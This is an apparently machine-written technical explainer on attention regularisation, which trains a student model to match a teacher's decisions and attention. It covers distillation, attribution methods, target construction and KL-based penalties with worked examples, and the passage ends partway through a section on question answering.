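# Attention regularisation: training a student model to attend where its teacher attends

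## Teachers, students and attention

Attention regularisation trains a machine-learning model, the student, to copy a teacher's decisions and to focus on the same parts of the input as the teacher. The teacher may be another model or a person. For example, a teacher might label this invented film review negative: "Two good actors, a fine score, and I still found it dreadfully boring." In ordinary training, the student receives only the review and its label, and has to learn from many such pairs which words go with which label. With attention regularisation, the student also receives a mark on the words "dreadfully boring", and an extra term in its training loss (the number that training reduces) penalises it for attending elsewhere.

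Highlights are useful because a label doesn't show which words support it. *Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a positive review in which the reviewer reports that newspaper critics found the film "dreadfully boring", disagrees with them, and recommends it. The annotator left "dreadfully boring" unmarked and highlighted "they couldn't be more wrong" and "this is one to see". A student trained only on labels would probably need a fair number of such reviews to learn that a complaint isn't always the reviewer's own.

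### Learning from a teacher's answers

The student learns the teacher's answers through knowledge distillation. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) traces the idea to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large ensemble, a group of models that predict jointly. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced the usual form of the procedure in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). A classifier assigns a probability to every possible answer, and even the probabilities of the wrong answers are informative. For example, a BMW is very unlikely to be mistaken for a garbage truck, but much less likely still to be mistaken for a carrot. The student therefore trains on the teacher's full set of probabilities, its "soft targets". A confident teacher puts nearly all the probability on one answer, so Hinton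 and colleagues first flatten the probabilities by dividing the scores used to compute them by a number called the temperature. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a small network made 146 test errors when it trained alone and 74 when it also matched the soft targets of a larger network, which itself made 67. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of distillation, because the small network had no other regularisation when it trained alone. Later methods, such as FitNets (2015), also trained the student to match the teacher's intermediate values. Attention regularisation is related to these methods, but its target can also come from a person.

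### How attention works

Attention is the step in which a model combines information from different parts of its input. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every layer the model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. To update the vector at one position, the model computes a query from that vector, and a key and a value from the vector at every position. The dot product of the query with each key is the score for that key's position. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight.

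Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer, the network design on which BERT and GPT rest. They write the computation for all positions at once:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of the matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* are the queries, keys and values, respectively. The sign ⊤ swaps the rows and columns of *K*, so the product *QK*⊤ contains the score of every query with every key. *d*ₖ is the number of entries in a query or key vector, and softmax works on each row separately.

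Dividing by √*d*ₖ keeps the scores to a reasonable size. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance *d*ₖ. Vaswani and colleagues use vectors of length 64, so without the division the scores would have a typical size of 8. Softmax would then put almost all the weight on one position, and they suspect that the gradients, the signals the network learns from, would become extremely small. Dividing by 8 brings the typical size back to 1.

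Each row of the softmax output has the form of a probability distribution, since its entries are positive and sum to 1. Attention regularisation depends on this because its loss term measures how far the student's attention is from the teacher's focus, which must be written in the same form.

A transformer runs several of these computations side by side in each layer. Each one is called an attention head and has its own learned matrices for producing queries, keys and values, so it computes its own attention weights. The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. One head may capture grammatical relations while another captures a different kind, which a single head would have to average together. The layers are stacked, each taking the previous layer's output as its input.

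*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) presented the language model of the same name, whose smaller version has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. Every position in a review therefore has 144 sets of attention weights, and anyone who wants to steer the model's attention has to choose which of them to steer.

The usual choice is the last layer's attention weights from the CLS token to the other tokens, because BERT classifies from the CLS token's vector. Devlin and colleagues put this extra token, whose name is short for "classification", in front of every input. It corresponds to no word in the text. Its vector in the last layer goes to a small classifier, which for film reviews outputs "positive" or "negative". Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so CLS can draw on every token after it, whereas in a left-to-right model such as GPT the first token can attend only to itself.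 The last layer's weights from CLS are therefore the closest to the decision. Pruthi and colleagues use these weights, averaged over the heads.

The last layer's attention weights are closest to the model's decision, but they don't necessarily explain it. By that layer, the vector at "boring" already contains information from the surrounding words, picked up through eleven earlier layers of attention. Researchers also dispute how far attention weights in general explain a model's output.

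### Agreeing with the teacher and being right

Pruthi and colleagues score a student by its simulation accuracy:

$$A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf{1}\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\big]$$

Here *f*ₛ(*x*) is the student's answer to the input *x* and *f*ₜ(*x*) is the teacher's. The bold **1** equals 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ, and 𝔼 is the average over inputs, in practice test inputs not used in training the student. A student that gives the teacher's answer on 450 of 500 unseen reviews has a simulation accuracy of 0.9.

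The formula does not use the true label. If the teacher mistakes a glowing review for a negative one, the student gets credit for making the same mistake, which ordinary accuracy would count as an error. The two measures can differ widely. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, calling simulation accuracy "top-1 agreement". On film reviews from the website IMDb, their teacher network was right 79.4 per cent of the time and its student 80.4 per cent, yet the two agreed on only 86.5 per cent of the reviews.

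High agreement can also be misleading, because two accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Stanton and colleagues point out that two independently trained models with accuracies of 95 and 75 per cent must agree on at least 70 per cent of inputs. The IMDb teacher of Pruthi and colleagues is 93.5 per cent accurate, so any other classifier of that accuracy would agree with it on at least 87 per cent of reviews. A simulation accuracy of 90 per cent would therefore be very little evidence by itself that a student had learned from this teacher.

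Both groups deal with this by adding a comparison. Stanton and colleagues train a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher and check how well it agrees with the first teacher. In their image experiments, it often agreed with the first teacher nearly as well as the student trained on that teacher's answers, which suggests that much of the agreement came from general competence. Pruthi and colleagues train the same kind of student with and without the teacher's focus, and attribute the difference in simulation accuracy to the focus.

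The student sees the teacher's focus only during training. Pruthi and colleagues compare this to university admissions. An applicant may study past applications along with the committee's decisions and comments on them, but she must predict the outcome of her own application without any comments. The restriction also prevents the teacher's highlights from giving away the answer at test time. If a teacher highlighted the first word of every positive review and the second word of every negative one, a student with access to those highlights at test time could score perfectly without learning anything about how the teacher reads reviews. The restriction rarely matters in practice, since anyone who can get the teacher's highlights for a new review can usually get the answer too.

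### What the method is for

Researchers train a student to attend where its teacher attends for three purposes, each of which requires different evidence: to get a better or smaller student, to evaluate explanation methods by how well they help a student learn, and to make the student reach its decisions for the same reasons as the teacher.

Someone who wants a better or smaller student should measure its accuracy on true labels and compare it with that of the same student trained without the extra signal. Agreement with the teacher is optional for this purpose and can even be a hindrance. In one experiment, Stanton and colleagues gave teacher and student the same architecture and added synthetic images to the student's training set. Agreement rose but accuracy fell. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, both rose, though accuracy only slightly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*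 (2025) also reports a strong positive correlation between agreement and the gain from distillation, again with teacher and student of the same kind and with small datasets, although agreement never reached 100 per cent. Agreement is therefore at best a rough guide to accuracy.

A student can also be used solely to evaluate attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to a model's decision. Pruthi and colleagues used seven such methods to select the top 10 per cent of tokens in film reviews. The most similar pair of methods shared about half of their tokens, and every other pair shared 30 per cent or less, where random selection would give 10 per cent. Methods that disagree this much cannot all be picking out the words that mattered most. Pruthi and colleagues therefore trained students using each method's marked tokens, keeping the number of tokens the same, and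 ranked the methods by the students' simulation accuracy. The test did not use true labels. Because the ranking might depend on the student's design, they repeated the test with several designs.

The hardest goal is to make the student decide for the teacher's reasons. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, give reason to doubt that this happens by itself. They distilled language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and tested them on 19 reasoning and instruction-following tasks. The smaller students improved by up to 10 per cent on average. But students that did well did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning steps, and on mathematics a student's performance did not correlate significantly with its agreement with the teacher. The measure of reasoning was crude, since it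 used BLEU, which scores overlapping word sequences, to compare the two models' written solutions. Two solutions can use the same method with hardly any wording in common, and shared wording does not prove that either model reached its answer by the steps it wrote.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, perfect agreement on answers would show that a student reasons as its teacher does. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much of the work on explanations relies on the assumption, but they do not endorse it. It seems too strong for a finite test set. If the reviews that contain "boring" also tend to contain "refund", a student that reacts to "refund" will agree with a teacher that reacts to "boring" until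 someone tests a review with only one of the two words. Evidence for shared reasons must come from interventions like this, in which a researcher changes the input or the model and checks whether both decisions change together.

Even a student that decided strictly by the highlighted words would have the teacher's reasons only if the highlight had captured them. Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the decision, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In practice, an explanation is plausible when it is close to the one people would have given. (Neither is the same as "fidelity", which in the distillation literature usually means a student's agreement with its teacher.) Suppose a teacher model called the invented review negative because "two good actors" had appeared mostly in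 bad reviews in its training data. The faithful highlight would then be "two good actors", which would look absurd. Highlighting "dreadfully boring" would be plausible but unfaithful.

People cannot tell the two apart by inspection. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, someone who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation's faithfulness would not need the explanation. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies and will fail on some inputs. The field has not agreed on how to measure that degree. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the available tests rest on different assumptions, their results can vary across tasks and models, and validating them is still an open problem.

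An unfaithful highlight may do no harm if the goal is to build a better student, and could even help. A student that learns to attend to "dreadfully boring" has learned something true about film reviews, regardless of how the teacher reached its prediction. But if the goal is to pass on the teacher's reasons, an unfaithful highlight defeats the purpose, because the student would learn reasons the teacher didn't use.

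## Building a target from the teacher's focus

To train a student on the teacher's focus, a researcher has to turn that focus into a target distribution, which gives each token of a training text a weight. The weights for each text must sum to 1, like the student's own attention weights. The researcher derives them from an attribution method's score for every token if the teacher is a model, or from the words the teacher highlighted if the teacher is a person.

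### Scoring the tokens

The simplest score for a token is the attention weight it receives in the teacher. Pruthi and colleagues compared this score with six others, all computed on the same BERT teacher.

Two of the methods, gradient norm and gradient × input, use plain gradients. The gradient at a token shows how fast the log-probability of the teacher's answer would change if the token's vector changed slightly. Gradient norm is the length of this gradient, so it is never negative. Gradient × input is the dot product of the gradient with the token's vector, and it is negative for a token that counts against the answer.

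Plain gradients describe only tiny changes, and they can miss a decisive word. For example, suppose an output rises in step with an input *x* until *x* = 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so both scores are 0, although the output would be 0 without the input. Integrated gradients solves this problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline, usually all zeros, to the actual input. Hernandez, Chang and Nordling (2025), in *Model compression using knowledge distillation with integrated gradients*, give the formula as:

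$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\beta(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\beta$$

Here *x*′ is the baseline, *F* is the model's output and β runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in output. The drawback is the amount of computation, as Pruthi and colleagues compute the gradient at 50 points on the line for every review.

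Layer conductance extends the same calculation to units inside the network. Pruthi and colleagues apply it to the teacher's first layer and combine the results into a score for each token. DeepLIFT also compares the input with a reference, but it passes the difference in output back through the network layer by layer and gives each unit a share. It therefore works where gradients are zero or jump.

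LIME scores words without using gradients. The researcher makes altered copies of the review, for instance by deleting words at random, and records the teacher's output for each copy. A simple linear model is then fitted to predict those outputs from the words present, and each word's weight in that model is its score. Pruthi and colleagues make twice as many copies as the review has tokens, which is a small number for estimating a weight for every word.

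Human highlights come without scores, since a word is either marked or not. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) collected 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab and had two or three people per post highlight the words that justified calling it hateful or offensive. These annotators marked about 5.5 tokens per post, and the average post has 23. Some of them highlighted posts they had not labelled, so they were justifying someone else's decision.

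The choice of method largely determines which words the student learns from. The overlaps that Pruthi and colleagues found between the methods' top 10 per cent of tokens were, pair by pair (in per cent):

| | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | LIME | DeepLIFT | Layer conductance | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 27 | | | | | |
| LIME | 13 | 11 | | | | |
| DeepLIFT | 22 | 28 | 11 | | | |
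| Layer conductance | 19 | 14 | 16 | 18 | | |
| Integrated gradients | 22 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 49 | |
| Attention | 30 | 17 | 15 | 25 | 22 | 24 |

LIME's agreement with any other method never exceeds 16 per cent, not far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. Even gradient norm and gradient × input, which start from the same gradients, agree on only 27 per cent. The only high agreement, 49 per cent, is between layer conductance and integrated gradients. These two are nearly the same calculation, so their agreement is weak evidence that either has found the right words.

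### From scores to weights

Suppose the teacher classifies the invented review as negative again: "Two good actors, a fine score, and I still found it dreadfully boring." An attribution method explains this classification by assigning scores of 0.9 to "boring", 0.6 to "dreadfully", 0.2 to "still", −0.3 to "fine", −0.4 to "good" and 0 to the other eight words. In this example, each word is one token and punctuation is ignored.

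Pruthi and colleagues sort the tokens by score and keep the top *k* per cent. With *k* = 15, this keeps two of the 13 words, "boring" and "dreadfully". Every other token gets a very small constant weight, ε, and the kept tokens share the rest equally. If ε is 0.001, the eleven other words take up 0.011, which leaves 0.4945 for each of the two kept words. The ε is presumably there to avoid taking the logarithm of zero in the loss. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (2019) omits ε, giving each of *d* highlighted tokens a weight of 1/*d* and all others 0.

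The cut-off makes attribution methods comparable, even though their scores are on different scales and some methods spread importance over many more tokens than others. If every method marks 30 tokens of a 300-token review, the student gets the same amount of information from each, so a better student suggests that the method chose better words.

However, the target no longer contains the ranking or sign of the scores. "Boring" scored 1.5 times as high as "dreadfully", but they get the same weight. "Good" counted against the verdict and "actors" had no effect on it, yet both get ε. Sorting by absolute size would keep strongly negative words, but then the student could not tell which words supported the verdict and which opposed it. A fixed percentage also works poorly when reviews differ in how much of their text matters.

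The percentage makes little difference when the scores are good. Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT students on 2,000 reviews with *k* at 5, 10, 20 and 40 per cent. With the teacher's attention as the source, simulation accuracy was 94.7, 95.2, 95.3 and 94.6 per cent, compared with 92.6 without a target. Attention was the most effective source at every setting. Raising *k* lowered accuracy more with gradient norm, from 92.8 per cent at *k* = 5 to 90.6 at *k* = 20 and 40, two points below the student that had no target.

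They also tried the teacher's whole attention vector as the target. With 500 training reviews, students given this target did 0.9 points better than those given only the top 10 per cent of tokens, a statistically significant difference. With 2,000 reviews, the gain was only 0.1 points. The finer weights seem to help mainly when there are few training examples.

### Hard and soft targets

A hard target gives all marked tokens the same weight, while a soft target gives each token its own weight. *Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues, 2022) makes soft targets by applying softmax directly to the scores, which gives tokens with negative scores low weights and preserves the ranking of the tokens.

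Softmax is sensitive to the scale of the scores. For the invented review, it gives "boring" 0.165, "dreadfully" 0.122 and "good" 0.045. Each of the eight words with a score of 0 gets 0.067, so together these irrelevant words get more than half the weight. If all the scores were ten times larger, "boring" alone would get 0.95. Top-*k* selection would give the same target in both cases.

The cut-off may explain why two studies that used integrated gradients with 1,000 film reviews got opposite results. Pruthi and colleagues used the top 10 per cent of tokens, and simulation accuracy rose from 91.5 to 92.6 per cent. Fernandes and colleagues used softmax, and it fell from 83.4 to 81.8 per cent. Fernandes and colleagues suggest the missing cut-off as a possible reason, but they also used different models and training settings, and computed the gradient at only 10 points to save time. These differences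 could also explain the conflict.

Mathew and colleagues faced the problem of scale with human highlights. They write each annotator's highlight as a row of ones and zeros, average the rows and apply softmax. The averages lie between 0 and 1, so a token that everyone marked can get at most *e*, or about 2.7, times the weight of a token that nobody marked. In a 23-token post where all the annotators marked the same five tokens, those five would get only 43 per cent of the weight. Dividing the averages by a temperature below 1 before the softmax increases that share. At 0.2, the five tokens would get about 98 per cent. Mathew and colleagues choose the temperature by testing on held-out data.

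Posts labelled normal have no highlights, and Mathew and colleagues give every token in them the same weight. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (Zhong, Shao and McKeown, 2019) does the same for texts with an empty label. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues, 2025) instead leaves out the attention term for such texts. That seems safer, because an even target trains the student to spread its attention over the whole text, and missing highlights don't mean that it should.

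Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018) argue in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* that human highlights, even where they exist, are poor substitutes for attention. Highlights are all-or-nothing, vary between annotators and aren't made with a particular model in mind. If an annotator highlights "they couldn't be more wrong", a hard target gives "be" as much weight as "wrong". Bao and colleagues trained classifiers on small sets of hotel reviews and got an average accuracy of 85.22 per cent with human highlights as the attention target. With "oracle" attention, taken from a model trained on far more labelled reviews, accuracy was 89.98 per cent, or about a third fewer errors. Some of that gain probably comes from the extra labels used to train the oracle rather than from the softness of its attention.

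An oracle isn't available when labels are scarce, so Bao and colleagues train a separate model to convert highlights into attention. It learns from plentiful beer reviews, using machine-made highlights and the attention of a well-trained classifier, and then converts human highlights on hotel reviews into attention targets. These targets cut errors by more than 15 per cent on average compared with the best alternative method.

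When several people highlight the same text, a hard target also requires a rule for combining their highlights. Eilertsen and colleagues keep a token if at least half of the available annotators marked it. With three annotators that is a majority, but with two a single mark is enough. They use the resulting ones and zeros as the target without scaling them to sum to 1, and train on the squared difference from the student's attention. This pulls the student towards the same attention weights as a scaled target would, but the loss can't reach zero when more than one token is marked. For example, if two words are marked, the closest that attention weights summing to 1 can get to (1, 1) is 0.5 each.

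Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, retrained this method with the tokens that most annotators marked (the majority), with the tokens that any annotator marked (the union), and with soft targets. They used token F1, which is 1 for a perfect match, to compare the student's attention with the human highlights. On the English posts of HateXplain, the soft target scored 0.68, the majority 0.65 and the union 0.61. On a Portuguese set of Instagram comments, where annotators agreed more, the majority scored 0.75, the soft target 0.66 and the union 0.56.

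Muscato and colleagues conclude that softer targets generally do better, but these figures are mixed. The soft versions also used soft labels and a different loss, and each result comes from a single random seed. The soft and majority versions differed in classification accuracy by about one point or less, while Eilertsen and colleagues had found a standard deviation of 0.7 points between runs on the English data. Soft targets probably help where annotators really disagree and make little difference elsewhere.

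### Fitting the target to the student

The teacher's focus often comes in different units from the student's attention. Human annotators mark words or stretches of characters, and two models may split the same text into different tokens. Eilertsen and colleagues map marked characters to tokens using each token's start and end positions in the text. The same method works between two models, using the characters or words they share.

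Splitting words into pieces can distort the weights. If the student's tokeniser splits "dreadfully" into two pieces and leaves "boring" whole, a target spread evenly over the pieces gives each a third, so "dreadfully" gets twice the weight of "boring". Dividing each word's weight among its pieces avoids this. Fernandes and colleagues do the reverse, adding up the scores of a word's pieces to get a score for the word. The target must also leave out padding, the empty positions that bring short texts up to a common length. Any highlight beyond the student's maximum length is lost.

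With images, the mismatch is between pixels and patches. A vision transformer cuts an image into squares and treats each one as a token. The one Fernandes and colleagues use divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 256 pixels each, and its attention weights apply to whole patches. Integrated gradients can score single pixels, so using those scores as an attention target means adding them up within each patch, which loses any finer detail. Hernandez and colleagues avoid this conversion by blending the pixel map into the training image, which changes the student's input but not the loss. They compute all the maps once, before training, so they don't have to rerun integrated gradients every time the student sees an image.

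When the target comes from the teacher's attention, the researcher also has to reduce many sets of weights to one. Averaging over heads is common, but it can produce a focus that no head had. If one head puts all its weight on "boring" and another puts all of it on "good", the average puts half on each. The choice of layers also matters, but its effect is inconsistent. With 500 film reviews, Fernandes and colleagues got a simulation accuracy of 83.0 per cent from the average over all layers and 80.9 per cent from the last layer alone. With 2,000 reviews, they got 90.1 per cent from the average and 91.5 per cent from the last layer.

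The same choice arises for the student. Eilertsen and colleagues train a single head in layer 8 and report that other heads, and other layers from 6 to 11, work about equally well. Muscato and colleagues found that attention averaged over all positions worked better than attention from the CLS token on the English posts, but worse on the Portuguese comments. Fernandes and colleagues learn the weight of each head during training.

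## Pulling the student's attention towards the target

Once every training text has a target distribution, the researcher adds a penalty to the student's loss that grows as the student's attention departs from the target. For a training text *x*, the loss is:

$$L=-\log p(\hat{y}\mid x)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,a)$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. Here *ŷ* is the teacher's answer and *p*(*ŷ*|*x*) is the probability that the student gives it, so the term is zero if the student is certain of that answer and rises as the probability falls. In the second term, *t* is the target, *a* is the student's attention, and λ is a positive number that sets how much the penalty counts. The KL divergence adds up a log-ratio over the tokens, weighting each one by the target:

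$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,a)=\sum_i t_i\,\ln\frac{t_i}{a_i}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

Pruthi and colleagues print a minus sign before λ in their version of the penalty, but a loss to be minimised needs a plus. With a minus, training would move the student's attention away from the target, and the loss could fall without limit as the weights on the marked tokens approached zero. The minus is probably a misprint, since they describe the term as a way to reduce the divergence, and their students did improve. *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* and Fernandes and colleagues both print a plus.

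For a BERT student, *a* is usually the last layer's CLS attention, averaged over the heads. The first term can change with the task. When the answer is a number rather than a class, Fernandes and colleagues use squared error and leave the attention term unchanged.

### One training step

Suppose the text is "the film was dreadfully boring" and the teacher highlights the last two words. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that the student has one attention head, λ is 1, and the target gives the other words zero weight.

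| | the | film | was | dreadfully | boring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Student's attention | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gradient on the score | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Attention after one step | 0.244 | 0.214 | 0.214 | 0.164 | 0.164 |

Words with a target of zero add nothing to the sum, so only the two marked words contribute to the divergence. Each adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), so the divergence is ln 5, or 1.609. If the student gives the teacher's answer a probability of 0.6, the classification term is 0.511 and the total loss is 2.12, with about three quarters of it coming from attention.

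The gradient in the third row is the attention minus the target. To see why, write *s*ᵢ for the score of token *i* before the softmax. Then ln *a*ᵢ equals *s*ᵢ minus the logarithm of the softmax's total, and because the target sums to 1, the divergence becomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,a)=\text{constant}-\sum_i t_i s_i+\ln\sum_j e^{s_j},\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial s_i}=a_i-t_i$$

Training moves each score against its gradient. With a step size of 1, the score of "boring" rises by 0.40 and that of "the" falls by 0.30. The softmax then gives each marked word a weight of 0.164, and the divergence is 1.115. After five such steps, each marked word has a weight of 0.36 and the divergence is 0.33. The pull on each marked score shrinks as the attention approaches the target, and by this point it has fallen from 0.40 to 0.14. With a hard target, the pull never reaches zero, because a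 softmax can't give any token a weight of exactly zero.

A real network can't adjust its scores one by one because it computes them from parameters that all texts share. A step that helps on one review may therefore hurt on another. The attention term changes the last layer's query and key matrices and everything in the layers below. It has no gradient on the last layer's value matrix or on the classifier, which learn only from the classification loss. The penalty therefore directly trains where the last layer collects information, but not what the student does with it.

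### Matching the positions

The divergence is defined only if both distributions cover the same positions. Even in the simple BERT case, the CLS token gives some attention to itself, so its weights on the other tokens sum to less than 1 and have to be rescaled.

The problem is larger when the teacher reads something the student can't. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2026) train language models to write out solutions to competition mathematics problems. The teacher is a frozen copy of the same model that reads the student's attempt alongside a verified solution. At each step, it may put much of its attention on that solution, which the student never sees. Arib and colleagues delete the attention weights on the solution and divide the remaining weights by their sum. For example, if the teacher puts 0.6 on the solution and 0.3 and 0.1 on two tokens of the problem,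 the targets for those two tokens are 0.75 and 0.25.

The rescaling keeps the ratios between the remaining weights, which still depend on the solution because it was in the teacher's input. But it discards how much of the teacher's total attention those weights made up. If 99 per cent was on the solution, the other 1 per cent is multiplied by a hundred and becomes the whole target, however little it affected the teacher's output.

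Arib and colleagues also pass no gradient to the teacher. This matters whenever the target comes from the model being trained, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by moving the target towards the student.

### The order of the two distributions

KL(*t*‖*a*) and KL(*a*‖*t*) are different penalties. The usual choice is KL(*t*‖*a*), called forward KL. It weights the log-ratios by the target, so the penalty is large when the student gives little attention to a marked token. Attention on unmarked tokens raises the penalty only because it leaves less for the marked ones. In the example, the student could move all the 0.80 it places on "the film was" onto "the" and the divergence would still be ln 5.

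Reverse KL weights the log-ratios by the student's attention, so every unmarked token that the student attends to adds a large penalty. The target for these tokens must be above zero, because otherwise the log-ratio would be infinite. If each unmarked token in the example has a target of ε = 10⁻⁶, the reverse divergence is about 9.7. If ε is 10⁻⁹, it is about 15.2 for the same student and highlight. Forward KL is about 1.609 in both cases. With a hard target, the arbitrary choice of ε therefore controls the strength of the reverse KL penalty.

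The two orders also treat careless highlights differently. Suppose the highlight is "they couldn't be more wrong", counted as five tokens with a target of 0.2 each. A student gives "be" only 0.001 of its attention and splits the rest equally among the other four tokens, which seems a sensible way to read the sentence. Forward KL is 0.88 and pulls the score of "be" upwards with a strength of 0.2, while reverse KL is 0.22 and pulls it upwards with a strength of only about 0.006. Forward KL thus makes the student attend to every word the annotator happened to include. Reverse KL would let the student ignore "be", but would penalise it for using any relevant word the annotator had left out. Highlights often leave out relevant words, especially when a researcher keeps only the top 10 per cent of tokens, so forward KL looks like the safer default for them.

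The choice between forward and reverse KL matters much less if the target gives unmarked tokens a non-negligible share. *Weigh Your Own Words* (2023), which applies attention regularisation to models that write replies to hate speech, gives the relevant tokens a fixed share and divides the rest evenly among the others. With a share of 0.9, the target in the example is 0.45 for each marked word and 0.033 for each other word. Forward KL is then 1.15 and reverse KL is 1.37. The student can also match a target like this with finite scores.

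Experiments show only small differences between the orders. *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs* (Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes, 2026) compared penalties on a classifier of head CT scans that assigns attention to each slice. It measured how well the attention picked out the slices with bleeding, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Forward KL scored 0.871, reverse KL 0.869 and squared error 0.834. Arib and colleagues compared both orders and the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is the mean of the two distributions' KL divergences from their average. On four mathematics competitions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 31.7 per cent with forward KL, 32.4 with reverse KL and 32.9 with Jensen-Shannon. The Jensen-Shannon divergence cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.693, so it needs no ε.

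Neither experiment tested a hard highlight, which is zero or nearly zero at most positions and is the case where the order should matter most. Harvey and colleagues used a smooth bell curve fitted to the model's own attention as the target, and Arib and colleagues used a teacher's full attention. Both targets are positive at every position.

Squared error did worst in the CT experiment, possibly because of the softmax. The gradient of the squared error on a score contains the student's current weight as a factor, so a token with little attention gets only a weak pull. In the five-word example, the pull on "boring" is 0.107, compared with 0.40 under forward KL. In a 300-token review with 30 marked tokens and a student that attends evenly, the pull on each marked token is 0.0002, compared with 0.03. Squared error would need a far larger λ to produce the same pull at the start of training. Harvey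 and colleagues tested all three penalties at λ = 1, which may be unfair to squared error.

### Averaging the heads

Averaging the heads before computing the penalty lets individual heads differ widely from the target. For example, if one head attends only to "dreadfully" and another only to "boring", their average matches the target exactly, although neither head does. If each head instead puts 0.98 on its own word and 0.005 on each of the other four, the average has a divergence of 0.015 from the target, while each head has a divergence of 1.97.

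Averaging also divides the pull equally among the heads only if they are identical. Otherwise, the heads that already attend to a marked word get most of it. Suppose two heads average to the attention in the example and both give "dreadfully" 0.10, but one gives "boring" 0.18 and the other 0.02. The pull on "boring" is then 0.324 in the first head and 0.044 in the second. The penalty therefore tends to increase attention to marked words mainly in heads that already attend to them, and changes the others little.

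This is probably an advantage when the target is a single highlight. Heads do different work, and forcing all twelve onto the same two words would leave none to attend to a negation elsewhere in the sentence. But a good match on average doesn't show whether any head attends as the teacher does.

The alternative is to compute a divergence for each head and average the divergences. Harvey and colleagues do this for models with several heads, giving each head its own target so that different heads can attend to different parts of the scan. When the teacher has the same design as the student, each teacher head can supply the target for the corresponding student head.

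Such a comparison can penalise differences that don't matter. Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, give the example of a layer that has to average over a whole image. One model might use one of its two heads for this and switch the other off. Another might use one head for the top half and one for the bottom half, and a third might split the image into left and right. All three layers compute the same thing, but a head-by-head comparison would rate them as very different. The order of the heads is also arbitrary, so the third head of one model need not correspond to the third head of another trained independently.

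Li and colleagues also measured how much information is lost by averaging attention maps across heads. They trained image classifiers that used a teacher's attention maps directly in place of their own. Accuracy was 85.1 per cent when each head used a separate map and 82.2 per cent when every head used the average map, compared with 83.0 per cent for a classifier that learned its own attention from scratch. This is evidence that heads need to differ from one another, but not evidence against a penalty on the average, which allows them to differ.

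*Weigh Your Own Words* averages the attention weights over the heads and then applies softmax "to restore a probability distribution". The softmax seems to be a mistake. Attention weights have normally been through a softmax already, and if these have, their average sums to 1 and a second softmax flattens it. In a 20-token text with two marked tokens, even if the average put all its weight on those two, they would have only about 15 per cent of it after the second softmax. The student could then never match a target that gave them 90 per cent, and the penalty would keep pushing it to change however well it attended.

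### Linking a question to its passage

In question answering, it often matters which word refers to which. Pruthi and colleagues use the question "who plays mabel's voice on gravity falls" with a passage about the actress Kristen Schaal that mentions "Mabel Pines" and "Gravity Falls". Human annotators paired each phrase in the question with the phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing. Simply highlighting all these words would not show which phrases are paired.

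Pruthi and colleagues therefore replace the divergence with what they call an attention alignment loss:

$$R=-\lambda\log\left(\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{k=1}^{|e|}a[\phi_k\to\pi_k]\right)$$

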